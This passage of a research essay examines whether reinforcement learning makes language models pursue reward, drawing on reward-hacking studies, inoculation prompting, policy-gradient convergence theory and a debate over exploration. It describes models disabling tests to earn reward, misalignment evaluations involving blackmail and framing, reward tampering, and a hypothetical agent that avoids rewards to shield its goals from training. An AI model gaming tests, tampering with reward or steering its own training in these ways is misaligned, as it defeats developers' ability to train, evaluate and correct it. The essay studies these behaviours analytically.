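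Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which honest work and cheating earn the same reward. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one program file, and a second file contains the test. The model earns the reward if the test passes, whether it does the arithmetic, changes the target in the first file, or rewrites the second file so that the test always passes. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models on this task. Two learned to cheat, and the rest got better at the arithmetic.

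The researchers then trained the honest models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2 per cent of which happened to contain cheating, before applying the same reward as before. Several of the larger models now began to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eventually cheated on 96.3 per cent of problems, almost always by disabling the test. A smaller related model, which had learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target number instead. Someone who saw only that a model's answers earned reward could not have told which of these things it was doing, let alone why.

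Even models that use the same hacks can turn out differently. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that language models that learned specification gaming on coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by trying to undermine oversight. Other models were trained with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the task) that presented hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. These models also used the hacks but did not become broadly misaligned.

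Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, describe that result and reproduce it with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and told the model about two ways to cheat. One of their inoculation prompts included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." They then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Two of the scores came from scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to do harm. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and in the other, it could frame a colleague for a financial violation.

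Models trained with and without an inoculation prompt both learned hacks that earned reward, and only the framing of the hacks differed. Models trained without the prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in individual runs, while those trained with it had scores very similar to those of models that never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny also tried to deliver the message before reinforcement learning, by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But when it went through reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had never seen the documents. In this experiment, a model's stated opinion of hacking poorly predicted how it would generalise from learning to hack.

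The prompt experiments are a less clean example than the table with three policies. A prompt is part of the model's situation, so models trained with different prompts have different training distributions. The researchers also measured harmful behaviour rather than goals. The results show that knowing which outputs earned reward is not enough to predict how a model will behave elsewhere, but they do not show whether any of the models pursued reward.

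The effect has not appeared in every experiment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained a smaller open model, Olmo-7B, under six prompts that ranged from forbidding the hacks to asking for them, and it learned to hack under all six. On the blackmail and framing scenarios, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts, the reverse of what MacDiarmid and colleagues found. This is weak evidence against the effect, however, because Golechha and colleagues trained with each prompt only once and misalignment was inconsistent throughout their experiments.

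In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models on varied coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to hack frequently without becoming broadly misaligned. When the researchers added a prompt that condemned hacking in the strongest terms, reward dipped and then recovered, and misalignment scores barely changed. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models probably learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to maximise reward, because the models cheated readily on tasks like those in training but often missed easy opportunities elsewhere. They acknowledge that longer or better training might have produced more consistent reward-seeking.

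It is also unclear why inoculation prompts work when they do. A model may learn to hack only when something like the prompt is present. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studied models that learned to write insecure code from examples, without reinforcement learning. The models rarely showed the resulting misbehaviour by default, but the prompt "You are evil" brought it out fairly easily. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), other researchers attribute part of the effect to simply having a fixed prompt during training, whatever it says. That would weaken the idea that the model learns from how the prompt describes the hacks. Even so, two models that earned reward by the same hacks would still behave differently afterwards.

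### The analogy with evolution

Humans are the most familiar example of selection for one thing producing creatures that want another. Evolution selected our ancestors for genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on genes). Yet people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible, as Langosco and colleagues point out. Turner used this example against the inference that selection for X produces an agent that aims at X. If the inference fails when X is genetic fitness, it is not a valid form of argument, and it cannot establish that training on reward produces an agent that aims at reward.

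Christiano agreed that humans don't effectively optimise for genetic fitness, but they seemed to him to have "a fairly strong desire to have fit grandchildren", and he expected further selection to strengthen it. On this view, evolution has moved people part of the way towards wanting what it selects for. Turner replied that he was criticising only the inference, which would be too weak on its own even if reinforcement learning did produce reward optimizers.

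Turner is right about the inference. A person who wants grandchildren, among many other things, is not therefore aiming at genetic fitness, so Christiano's observation doesn't refute the counterexample. But on the question of what training will probably produce, the analogy with evolution doesn't clearly favour Turner, because it can equally well illustrate a slow drift towards pursuing the quantity being selected for.

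Two differences between evolution and gradient ascent make it easier for training to produce an agent that aims at reward than it was for evolution to produce one that aims at fitness, but they do not make the selection inference valid. For most of human history nobody had the concept of a gene, so nobody could have aimed at spreading their genes, whereas a language model has learned about reward from text before it receives any. Evolution also works on genomes, which influence what people want only through years of growth and learning, while gradient ascent adjusts the network that chooses the actions.

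### How likely reward pursuit is

If several policies earn the same return, seeing that return does not change their relative odds. Suppose that, before training, a developer gives a probability of 0.20 to getting a policy that aims for the coin, 0.25 to one that moves right, 0.05 to one that raises the reward counter, and 0.50 to one that fails at the game. The trained agent then earns 1 in every episode. This rules out failure, so the other probabilities double to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. Reward pursuit is now more likely than before, but still only a quarter as likely as aiming for the coin. A developer who initially thought reward pursuit was the most likely of the three would still think so.

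High reward is not evidence for or against a model pursuing reward rather than something that went along with reward in training, provided both goals would have earned the same return. If pursuing reward earns more in training than the alternatives do, as Christiano expects for systems that understand the world well, a very high return is evidence that the model pursues reward.

Reward pursuit can itself be the unintended goal that goal misgeneralisation produces, although misgeneralisation is sometimes treated as a reason to expect any goal but that one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that reward tampering (altering the reward or the mechanism that computes it) can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant whose developers reward it for code changes that people judge to be good. It ends up trying to get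 people to click the "merge" button that accepts a change. At first it writes useful code, because that is the best way to get the click, but once it understands its situation better, it turns to bribery.

Shah and colleagues say that training can yield either the intended goal or another one, but that their account does not predict which. Many of their examples were designed to produce an unintended goal, so they reveal little about how often that happens. None of the games described here gave the agent a way to raise its reward without doing the task, so none tested whether it would do so, which is what defines a reward optimizer.

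## Local and global maxima

The reader who questioned Turner wondered whether he was only noting that training can stop at a local maximum. If so, his argument would depend on gradient ascent working badly, and a better training algorithm would weaken it. Mathematicians have proved many results about when gradient ascent reaches the best policy and when it gets stuck, but these results concern how much reward the trained policy earns, not what it aims at.

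### Peaks, passes and plateaus

A global maximum is a parameter setting with the highest expected return. A local maximum is a setting that no small change improves. Every global maximum is therefore also a local one, but a local maximum may have a much lower return than the best setting. A saddle point has zero slope, like a smooth maximum, but some small changes raise the return and others lower it, as at the top of a mountain pass. A plateau is a region where the slope is zero or close to it, although settings elsewhere have higher returns. Gradient ascent hardly moves on a plateau, so someone who watches only the return can easily mistake one for a maximum.

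Suppose that a policy has one parameter, x, and that the slope of its expected return is −x(x − 1)(x − 3). If the return is 0 at x = 0, the curve is

J(x) = −x⁴/4 + 4x³/3 − 3x²/2

The slope is zero at three points: a local maximum at x = 0 with height 0, a local minimum at x = 1 with height −0.42, and the global maximum at x = 3 with height 2.25. At x = 0.9 the slope is −0.189, so ascent in small steps moves left and ends at x = 0. At x = 1.1 the slope is 0.209, so ascent moves right and ends at x = 3. The returns at the two starting points are almost equal (−0.407 and −0.406), so we could not predict from them that one run will end 2.25 higher than the other.

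For many policies, the curve of expected return has no highest point. The expected return of the one-parameter trash robot is p, its probability of binning the can, which gets closer to 1 as θ grows but never reaches it. When researchers say such a policy converges to the global optimum, they mean its return approaches the best possible value. The robot's curve also has a plateau. At θ = −10 its slope is about 0.000045, so a step with a learning rate of 1 changes almost nothing, even though the robot leaves nearly every can on the floor.

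### When every action has its own parameter

The strongest guarantees apply to tabular softmax policies. These have a separate parameter for every action in every situation and choose each action with probability proportional to e raised to its parameter. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that gradient ascent on such a policy approaches the best possible return from every situation. The proof assumes small enough steps, exact gradients (calculated from all possible outcomes, not estimated from samples), and episodes that can start in any situation.

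The result is not obvious, because the landscape isn't a simple dome on which every uphill path leads to the top. It depends on the formula for the slope. For the parameter of action a in situation s, the slope is

d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits the situation, A(s, a) is the action's advantage, and γ is the discount factor. If the policy visits every situation and gives every action some probability, all the slopes can be zero only when all the advantages are zero. In that case no action anywhere improves on what the policy already does, so the policy is optimal. No ordinary parameter setting can therefore be a local maximum below the best return. The remaining danger is that the parameters grow without limit while the policy becomes ever more certain of a wrong action, and much of the proof goes into excluding this.

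The assumption about starting situations matters. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of situations in which every episode starts at one end and only the far end brings reward. If the policy gives the correct action a probability below 1/4 at every link, then by their bound the slope for a chain with 600 intermediate links is below 10⁻⁷¹, even though the best policy's discounted return is at least 75 higher than this policy's. No realistic amount of training would get across this plateau.

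*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows how fast tabular ascent converges. In a bandit problem, which has only one situation, the shortfall from the best reward after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. With three actions that start out equally likely, the shortfall is at most 0.045 after 1,000 steps. But if the best action starts at a probability of 0.01, the bound is too loose to be useful for at least the first 10,000 steps.

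*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example in which three actions earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. One policy starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for these actions, and another starts with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Each action's parameter changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. For the first policy, the best action's parameter grows almost six times as fast as the second-best action's, and training soon succeeds. For the other policy, the second-best action's parameter grows more than four times as fast as the best action's, so the policy first becomes nearly certain to choose the action that earns 0.9. The paper reports that this policy then needs more than 7,000 steps to escape.

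The trap partly maintains itself. As long as the policy occasionally tries the action that earns 0.1, its average reward can stay below 0.9. The second-best action then earns more than average, so training makes it even more likely. The best action gains probability slowly because its probability is already low. Mei and Osband propose an update that gives less weight to actions with negative advantage, especially rare ones. They prove that a limiting version, which drops all actions with negative advantage, reaches the best tabular policy and escapes such traps much faster.

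The delay can become extremely long when there are many situations. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks with at most three actions per situation. Even with exact gradients and all actions equally likely at the start, the number of steps the algorithm needs grows faster than exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how far ahead rewards matter. The tasks contain a chain of key situations. Up to a constant factor, the time needed to learn each one is at least the time needed for the situation two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring that factor, if one situation takes 1,000 steps, the situation two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the one two places after that takes more than 5 million.

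The natural policy gradient avoids this delay. For a tabular softmax policy, it adds a multiple of each action's advantage to that action's parameter without first multiplying by the action's probability, so a good action is not held back by being rare. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this method comes within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 steps. Li and colleagues count PPO among the methods based on the natural gradient and suggest that this helps explain why such methods do better in practice.

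### When actions share parameters

A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update that improves one choice may worsen another. This can create local maxima that do not exist for a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every action in every situation.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, show this with four actions and two parameters, which we can call u and v. The policy prefers actions with higher scores:

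| Action | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −2v |
| B | 8 | v |
| C | 7 | −u |
| D | 6 | 2u |

The policy can favour A only if v is negative, and B only if v is positive. Moving from B to A therefore means passing through v = 0, where A and B have equal scores and C and D take a substantial share of the choices. At v = 0, the expected reward never exceeds about 7.66, whatever the value of u. Once gradient ascent has raised the expected reward above 7.66 with v positive, it cannot reach A in small steps without lowering the expected reward. In a run that started at u = 6 and v = 8, the expected reward settled at 8.

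Swapping the scoring formulas of B and C lets ascent with a suitable step size reach A from every starting point. After the swap, some values of u and v (such as −1 for both) rank the four actions by reward, which is impossible in the version where ascent fails. The paper proves that ascent succeeds whenever such a ranking is possible and the actions' features meet one further condition. Success also depends on the algorithm. The natural gradient reaches A in the version where ordinary ascent fails, but gets stuck in a third version where ordinary ascent succeeds.

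Gradient ascent may fail to find a good solution even when the network is large enough to represent it. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three actions and two parameters. Some setting of the parameters makes the scores exactly equal to the rewards, yet from some starting points ascent never reaches the best action, whatever the learning rate.

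Shared parameters can also cause trouble when actions have delayed effects. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) gives an example that amounts to an agent moving between two rooms. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step it stays in the left room, 0 for each step it stays in the right room, and −2 for changing rooms. It cannot tell the rooms apart, so a single number θ sets its probability of choosing "right" in both. With the example's discount factor and starting probabilities, always choosing "left" gives a total reward of −5.4, and always choosing "right" gives −1.2.

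Yet always choosing "left" is a local optimum. An agent in the left room that chooses "right" once and then returns to "left" is penalized for two moves, which raises its total discounted penalty from 5 to 6.8. The benefit comes only from choosing "right" several times in a row. If θ is tiny, the probability of choosing "right" twice in a row is about θ², which is too small to affect the slope at θ = 0. Training that starts with θ below about 0.32 therefore leads to "left", and training that starts above it leads to "right". An agent that could tell the rooms apart could first learn to stay in the right room, and moving there would then be worthwhile.

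Developers often penalise a language model for moving away from a reference policy, as GRPO does. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses gradient ascent on an objective of this kind, for a single situation and a policy with linear scores. The objective is not concave overall, but under certain conditions it behaves like a concave function near the reference policy, and exact updates keep the policy in that region. The policy is then guaranteed to converge to the best trade-off between reward and the penalty, which may earn less reward than the best policy.

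### When the gradient comes from samples

Real training estimates the gradient from samples, and unlucky samples may nearly eliminate the best action early on. Sampled softmax ascent eventually recovers, whereas the two-action algorithm that Williams described can settle on the worse action permanently. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that the updates in sampled softmax ascent never shrink any action's probability too fast, so it keeps sampling every action and eventually converges to the best one. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the guarantee of eventual convergence to every constant learning rate. Lin and colleagues proved similar results for shared parameters, but only if the features meet conditions like those for the four-action example.

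These results apply to bandits, and convergence can take a very long time. None of the theorems covers a language model trained with PPO or GRPO on long tasks, so they don't guarantee that such training reaches the highest possible reward or show that it usually stops far short.

When situations share parameters, an update can also work better in practice than theory suggests. Mei and Osband found a case of such sharing in which their own update can stop at a suboptimal policy. But when they used it to train a small neural network to classify handwritten digits from rewards, it still recovered from bad starting points faster than the standard update.

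### Why results on supervised learning do not carry over

In supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with correct answers, bad local minima of the error are less of a problem than researchers once feared. Large networks can often reach almost zero error on their training examples, even if the labels are random. Proofs explain this for some very wide or simplified networks, but small networks can get stuck, and no general theorem rules this out for large ones.

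Supervised learning uses a fixed set of examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy's own actions determine which situations it encounters and which outcomes it observes. The policy learns nothing directly from situations it never reaches.

Expected reward also has a different shape from the usual supervised objective, log p. Suppose a teacher tells the trash robot that binning the can was correct, and training raises log p. At θ = −10 the slope is 1 − p, or almost 1, so the robot quickly corrects its confident mistake. If training instead raises the expected reward, p, the slope is p(1 − p), or about 0.000045, so the robot is on a plateau and learns very slowly. The success of large supervised networks is therefore not good evidence that training on reward finds a global maximum.

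### Ten questions and a faulty answer key

Even if it always did, the model's goal would remain open. Suppose that a program grades a model on ten questions, giving one point for each answer that matches its key, and that the key is wrong about one question. Four models could score as follows:

| Model | Score | Does it pursue reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly about what the grader will accept | 10 | Yes |
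| Recites a memorised copy of the key | 10 | No |
| Answers truthfully | 9 | No |
| Reasons about the grader but misjudges it on three questions | 7 | Yes |

The two models that reason about the grader choose their answers because they expect the grader to reward them. The memorised copy is a list that links questions to answers, and it contains nothing about a grader or points. The truthful model knows the subject and says what is true. Two of these four models get the highest possible score and two score lower, and each pair includes one model that pursues reward and one that doesn't.

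Someone who knows only that training reached the global maximum can rule out the models that scored 9 and 7. The two remaining models, one that reasons about the grader and one that recites the key, have the same score. A developer could distinguish them by telling both that the grader now accepts only the answer "B". The model that reasons about the grader would switch to "B", while the other would keep reciting the old key.

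The memorised copy is not a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because it has no reliable preference for reward over correct answers. On the faulty question it gives the answer that earns the point instead of the correct one, but given a new set of questions with a different mistake in the key, it would have no tendency to find the mistake and exploit it.

A policy's goal is independent of its score only up to a point. If training included every kind of situation in which an agent could get reward without doing the task, and the policy earned the highest possible return in all of them, it would take the reward every time. That would make it a reward optimizer over those situations. It still might not be reward-seeking, because a large enough collection of habits could produce the same choices. Real training distributions are much narrower than this.

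### Whether the lower scores are local maxima

Whether a parameter setting is a local maximum depends on how small changes to the parameters would affect the score, so we cannot tell from the scores of 9 and 7 alone whether the truthful model and the mistaken one are local maxima.

If the policy has a separate parameter for every answer to every question, neither model is a local maximum. Suppose the truthful model gives the key's wrong answer a probability of 0.01 on the faulty question. Raising that answer's parameter increases the expected score and doesn't affect the other nine questions. The slope is about 0.01 × 0.99, so the score rises slowly at first, but it keeps rising toward 10. The mistaken model can improve in the same way on its three questions.

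The truthful model is at a local maximum only if every small change that makes the key's wrong answer more likely loses at least as much reward on the other nine questions as it gains on that one. This could happen if the same parameters made the model truthful on all ten questions and no small change could make an exception for one. Likewise, the mistaken model is at a local maximum only if every small change that corrects some of its beliefs about the grader loses at least as much reward elsewhere as it gains. These are substantial assumptions, because large networks have many parameters and are good at learning exceptions. In practice, a truthful model is perhaps more likely to stay at 9 because it almost never gives the key's wrong answer than because it is at a true local maximum.

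We can't infer a model's goal from its high reward even if training reaches the global maximum, so Turner's objection to that inference does not depend on training falling short of it.

### Suboptimality or identifiability

Christiano asked Turner a similar question. Christiano agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies, but he could not tell how much of Turner's case relied on this. Turner might instead have been arguing that optimal policies need not represent reward at all, since a complicated collection of heuristics could be faster or simpler. Christiano also thought Turner had dismissed the opposing argument too easily. He held that if one model scores better than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to find the better one, even though training might get stuck at a local maximum.

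Another commenter replied that he read the essay as mainly about identifiability, meaning whether the reward a model earns is enough to determine how it thinks. If it isn't, predicting that a model will choose to get reward without doing the task requires an argument beyond its performance. He saw a second argument in the essay, that an agent can preserve its existing motives by influencing its own training. That argument does depend on local search, because the agent's current behaviour affects which policies training can reach.

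Turner put more weight on this second argument in his reply to Christiano. He wrote that his claim was mostly about exploration and about agents that influence their own updates, such as an agent that avoids a more rewarding berry. He conceded that an agent forced to tamper with its reward would learn to do so. He also said that the argument that the better-scoring model should win might be a good reason to expect that outcome, but that it did not explain how training would get there.

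The commenter's reading is the stronger defence of Turner's objection to the selection inference, but it covers only models that earn the same reward, such as the two that score 10. It gives no reason to expect the truthful model, which earns one point less, to survive. If pursuing reward earns strictly more than every alternative, anyone who predicts that training will still produce something else has to rely on the limits of local search, and Christiano's objection then applies fully.

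### Where maxima still matter

When the grader is flawed, the global maximum differs from the behaviour the developer wants. The intended answers score 9 out of 10, so perfect training produces a model that answers the faulty question wrongly. The developer would be better off if training got stuck at 9. Christiano acknowledged that an alignment strategy might try to exploit gradient descent's failure to find the optimum. He said that people working on alignment at AI companies discuss this a good deal, but he was sceptical of most concrete proposals. If the key were corrected, the truthful model would score 10, but so would any model that reasoned correctly about the corrected grader. Apart from changing where the maximum lies, a flawed grader can also give a model that reasons about the grader an advantage over one that does the task.

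Local search also makes the result depend on where training starts, as it did for the policies that began at 0.9 and 1.1. This can happen even when every run reaches a global maximum. Suppose a policy has two parameters, x and y, and its expected return is −(x + y − 4)². Every setting in which x and y add up to 4 is a global maximum. Ascent always changes both parameters by the same amount, so a run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (2, 2), and one that starts at (3, 0) ends at (3.5, 0.5). Both get the highest possible return, but training leaves the difference between x and y unchanged. If x measured how strongly a policy responded to the task and y how strongly it responded to signs of what the grader wanted, a policy that started out responding more strongly to one would still do so after training.

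Language models start reinforcement learning with parameters from earlier training on text, and this earlier training can affect which high-reward policy they end up with. For example, Khalifa and colleagues used a few tainted worked examples to turn honest models into cheats without changing the reward. Honest work and cheating earned equal reward, so the models may have reached different points on the same ridge of equal reward rather than separate local maxima.

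## How the model's own behaviour limits what training reaches

The expected-return curves in the previous section account for every action, including those the policy almost never takes. In real training, the algorithm has only the episodes that the policy produces. The actions and rewards in those episodes determine the next update, and the updated policy then produces new episodes. If the policy never takes an action, the reward for that action never enters the data, however large it is.

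Supervised learning has no such loop, because its examples are fixed in advance. The loop is longer in deep Q-learning, because the program learns from a store of past experience. Turner pointed out that the store's contents depend on past policies, which depend on past updates, which depend on what the store held before.

### The raspberry and the blueberry

Turner illustrated the problem with an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for reaching a raspberry. A new task adds a blueberry worth 100, but the agent has to get through a maze to reach it. Turner argued that training would not necessarily force the agent to get the blueberry.

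Suppose the maze has 20 junctions with two exits each, the agent picks the correct exit half the time, and it eats a raspberry whenever it fails to reach the blueberry. It then reaches the blueberry in about one episode in a million. We can treat this as a single choice by a softmax policy with one parameter for each berry. The slope for the blueberry's parameter is its probability times its advantage, 0.000001 × 99, or about 0.0001. Since the slope is positive, the policy is on a plateau rather than at a local maximum. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, it would leave the plateau after about 5,000 steps.

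The exact gradient, however, depends on the blueberry's reward, and the algorithm gets no information about that reward until the agent reaches a blueberry. A batch of 1,000 episodes has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing an episode where this happens. In any other batch, every episode earns the average reward of 1, so if that average is the baseline, the policy does not change. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an update after every episode, reaching the blueberry once would raise its probability from one in a million to over 99 per cent, but the training run may well end before that happens.

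### Avoiding the blueberry on purpose

So far the agent has missed the blueberry only because it rarely gets through the maze. Turner also made a stronger claim, about what he called a "smart reflective agent". This agent wants raspberries and understands how training works. It predicts that if it ate the blueberry, the next update would make it seek blueberries and so collect fewer raspberries. It therefore stays out of the maze to keep its present goal. AI safety researchers call it gradient hacking when a model deliberately influences its own updates. Turner reasoned in the same way about reward tampering. If a robot wants the trash put away and foresees that pressing its own reward button would make it care about presses instead, it has a reason not to press.

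Rare exploration can limit what any policy learns, even one with no goals, and a developer can fix it by moving the blueberry to the entrance. Deliberate avoidance, by contrast, requires an agent that has a goal, can predict how an update would change that goal, and acts on the prediction. Moving the blueberry closer would not lead such an agent to eat it, but the agent would have to avoid blueberries almost without fail. If it ate one in every 10,000 episodes on average, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of eating at least one within 30,000 episodes, and in the softmax example one blueberry was enough to change the policy. A developer could also make the agent take some actions at random.

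By this argument, an agent would protect whatever goal it had when it began to reason this way, including a goal of getting reward. Turner's conclusion therefore also depends on his expectation that agents will come to care about things that accompanied reward in training before they care about reward itself.

### Predicting reward and wanting it

One commenter objected that Turner had assumed a "bizarre combination" of abilities. The commenter argued that an agent that can predict how the blueberry would change it can also predict the reward of 100, and that any sensible agent that plans with a model of the world would then seek that reward. The commenter was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would take the blueberry. The commenter added that if such programs avoided large updates, they could not learn at all, because every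 newly discovered good plan would cause a large update, as the blueberry would.

Another commenter replied that an agent can use one part of the system to predict what will happen and another, a learned value function, to estimate how good a situation is. Designers have good reason to include a value function, because a chess program has to recognise a promising position long before it can foresee checkmate. But the learned estimates may not match the reward, so the agent could correctly predict the blueberry and still rate it below a raspberry. The first commenter answered that EfficientZero already uses a learned value function and works well. On this view, the fact that value functions can be wrong does not show that they often are.

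Turner replied that people avoided vices long before anyone knew about the brain's reward circuits, because they noticed that giving in once made it harder to resist the next time. He was not sure when an agent would begin to do this, and said he had only been describing one set of conditions under which training would miss the global maximum.

The objection is convincing for EfficientZero, which was programmed to choose plans by their predicted reward and value. It is less convincing for a language model trained with PPO or GRPO, because no programmer has written such a rule into the policy, and whether training creates one is the question in dispute. A model might predict its reward accurately without pursuing it. Turner draws a similar distinction in a footnote to his essay, suggesting that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation is search performed as it acts.

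### What convergence theorems require

Some theorems do guarantee that an algorithm will find the blueberry. One such algorithm is value iteration, which requires a full description of the environment. It keeps a table with a value for every situation and repeatedly replaces each value with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next situation. The blueberry's value spreads backwards through the maze, one junction per round. If getting the blueberry takes 20 steps and γ is 0.9, going for it is worth about 13.5 at the entrance, which is still far more than a raspberry is worth. The agent does not have to try anything, because the calculation covers every action in every situation.

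Q-learning has no such description, and its estimate for an action changes only when the agent takes that action. Suppose a Q-learner estimates 1 for the raspberry and 0 for the blueberry, and always picks the higher. It will never pick the blueberry, so it will never correct the 0. The standard convergence theorem therefore assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely. A few tries are not enough, because rewards may be random and each estimate depends on later estimates that are still changing.

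Programmers usually meet this condition by having the agent act at random in, say, 1 per cent of its decisions. That is plenty when the berries are side by side. In a maze where the agent would prefer to turn back at each of 20 junctions, it has to make the right random choice 20 times running, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. The theorem still holds, but training would take far too long to reach the result.

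Turner gave the example of a drug on the other side of the world. If value iteration governed people, the drug's high reward would spread back to wherever they were, and they would have to go and take it. People are not compelled to do this. Turner argued that an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so capable agents will not explore this way or try reward tampering. In his view, the convergence theorems do not apply to them "even in spirit".

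He is right that no robot can try everything, but his conclusion goes too far. A theorem's conclusion can still hold when its conditions fail, for instance because a network learns about an untried action from similar ones. The danger he describes also depends on the setting. A language model that attempts something foolish in an isolated coding exercise usually fails only that exercise, and developers can run thousands of attempts. Turner himself acknowledged that an agent might hit its reward button by accident early in training and learn to do it again. He advised keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

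### Do language models learn anything new?

Researchers disagree about how far exploration reaches in practice when language models are trained. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer, for example to a mathematics problem. Some researchers argue that this training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, which is called sharpening. Others argue that it can also teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

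The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they started from, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and overtook them. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems held out of training show the trade-off as training continues:

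| Training steps | pass@1 (per cent) | pass@256 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On a 30-problem competition paper, another trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that its base model could solve. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set and found at least one sound solution for 24, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success.

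Yue and colleagues attribute this limit to the model learning only from its own answers. Most strings of words are nonsense, so an answer far from what the base model would write almost always fails. They also tested distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, and the distilled model beat its base model at every k. This suggests that a network of that size can represent the better solutions but rarely produces them in its own attempts.

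Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question when every sampled answer is wrong, as can happen with very hard problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that a model had needed a little more than 32 tries to solve and ten that it had narrowly failed to solve in 256. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then went back to GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The method also changed which problems the models practised on, so the teacher's solutions may not account for the whole gain.

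The critics of Yue and colleagues dispute what a falling pass@256 means. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that a problem a model solves one time in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise the figure, but it can concentrate the model on a few solutions and make other problems harder to solve. Larger losses may therefore hide gains. Chen and colleagues found that some problems a base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems could no longer be solved. This account fits one result from Yue and colleagues, in which pass@256 on an easier set of problems rose from 96.2 to 97.2 per cent in the first 150 steps and fell to 95.4 by the end.

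In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight. They scored each wrong answer as −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so even uniform failure shifted probability from the failed answers to others. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on two harder test sets. The gains from their full method are modest. It raised pass@256 by 0.4 points or less on three of four test sets, and the 10-point gain on the fourth amounts to three problems in a 30-problem competition. All these results come from one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

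It is also hard to tell when a problem is beyond a model. A model that solves a problem in 0.2 per cent of its attempts will still fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent during training in a small model working on school mathematics. They take this as proof that the model had the knowledge before training. The starting figure shows that for most of the problems, but the rise is no evidence for it and is the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported. A single run described in *What Broke & Why* did show narrowing, with pass@1 rising by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

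Sharpening may itself produce new abilities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time solves the whole problem in 0.24 per cent of its attempts. If training raises each step to 70 per cent, that rises to about 17 per cent. To test this, they trained models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra, then gave them chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps, although some individual skills got worse.

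An agent in the maze that takes the right exit half the time reaches the blueberry once in a million episodes. If it practises on other mazes and learns to take the right exit 90 per cent of the time, it will reach the blueberry in about 12 per cent of episodes, even though it has never been rewarded for doing so. A behaviour that is unlikely at the start of training therefore may not stay rare.

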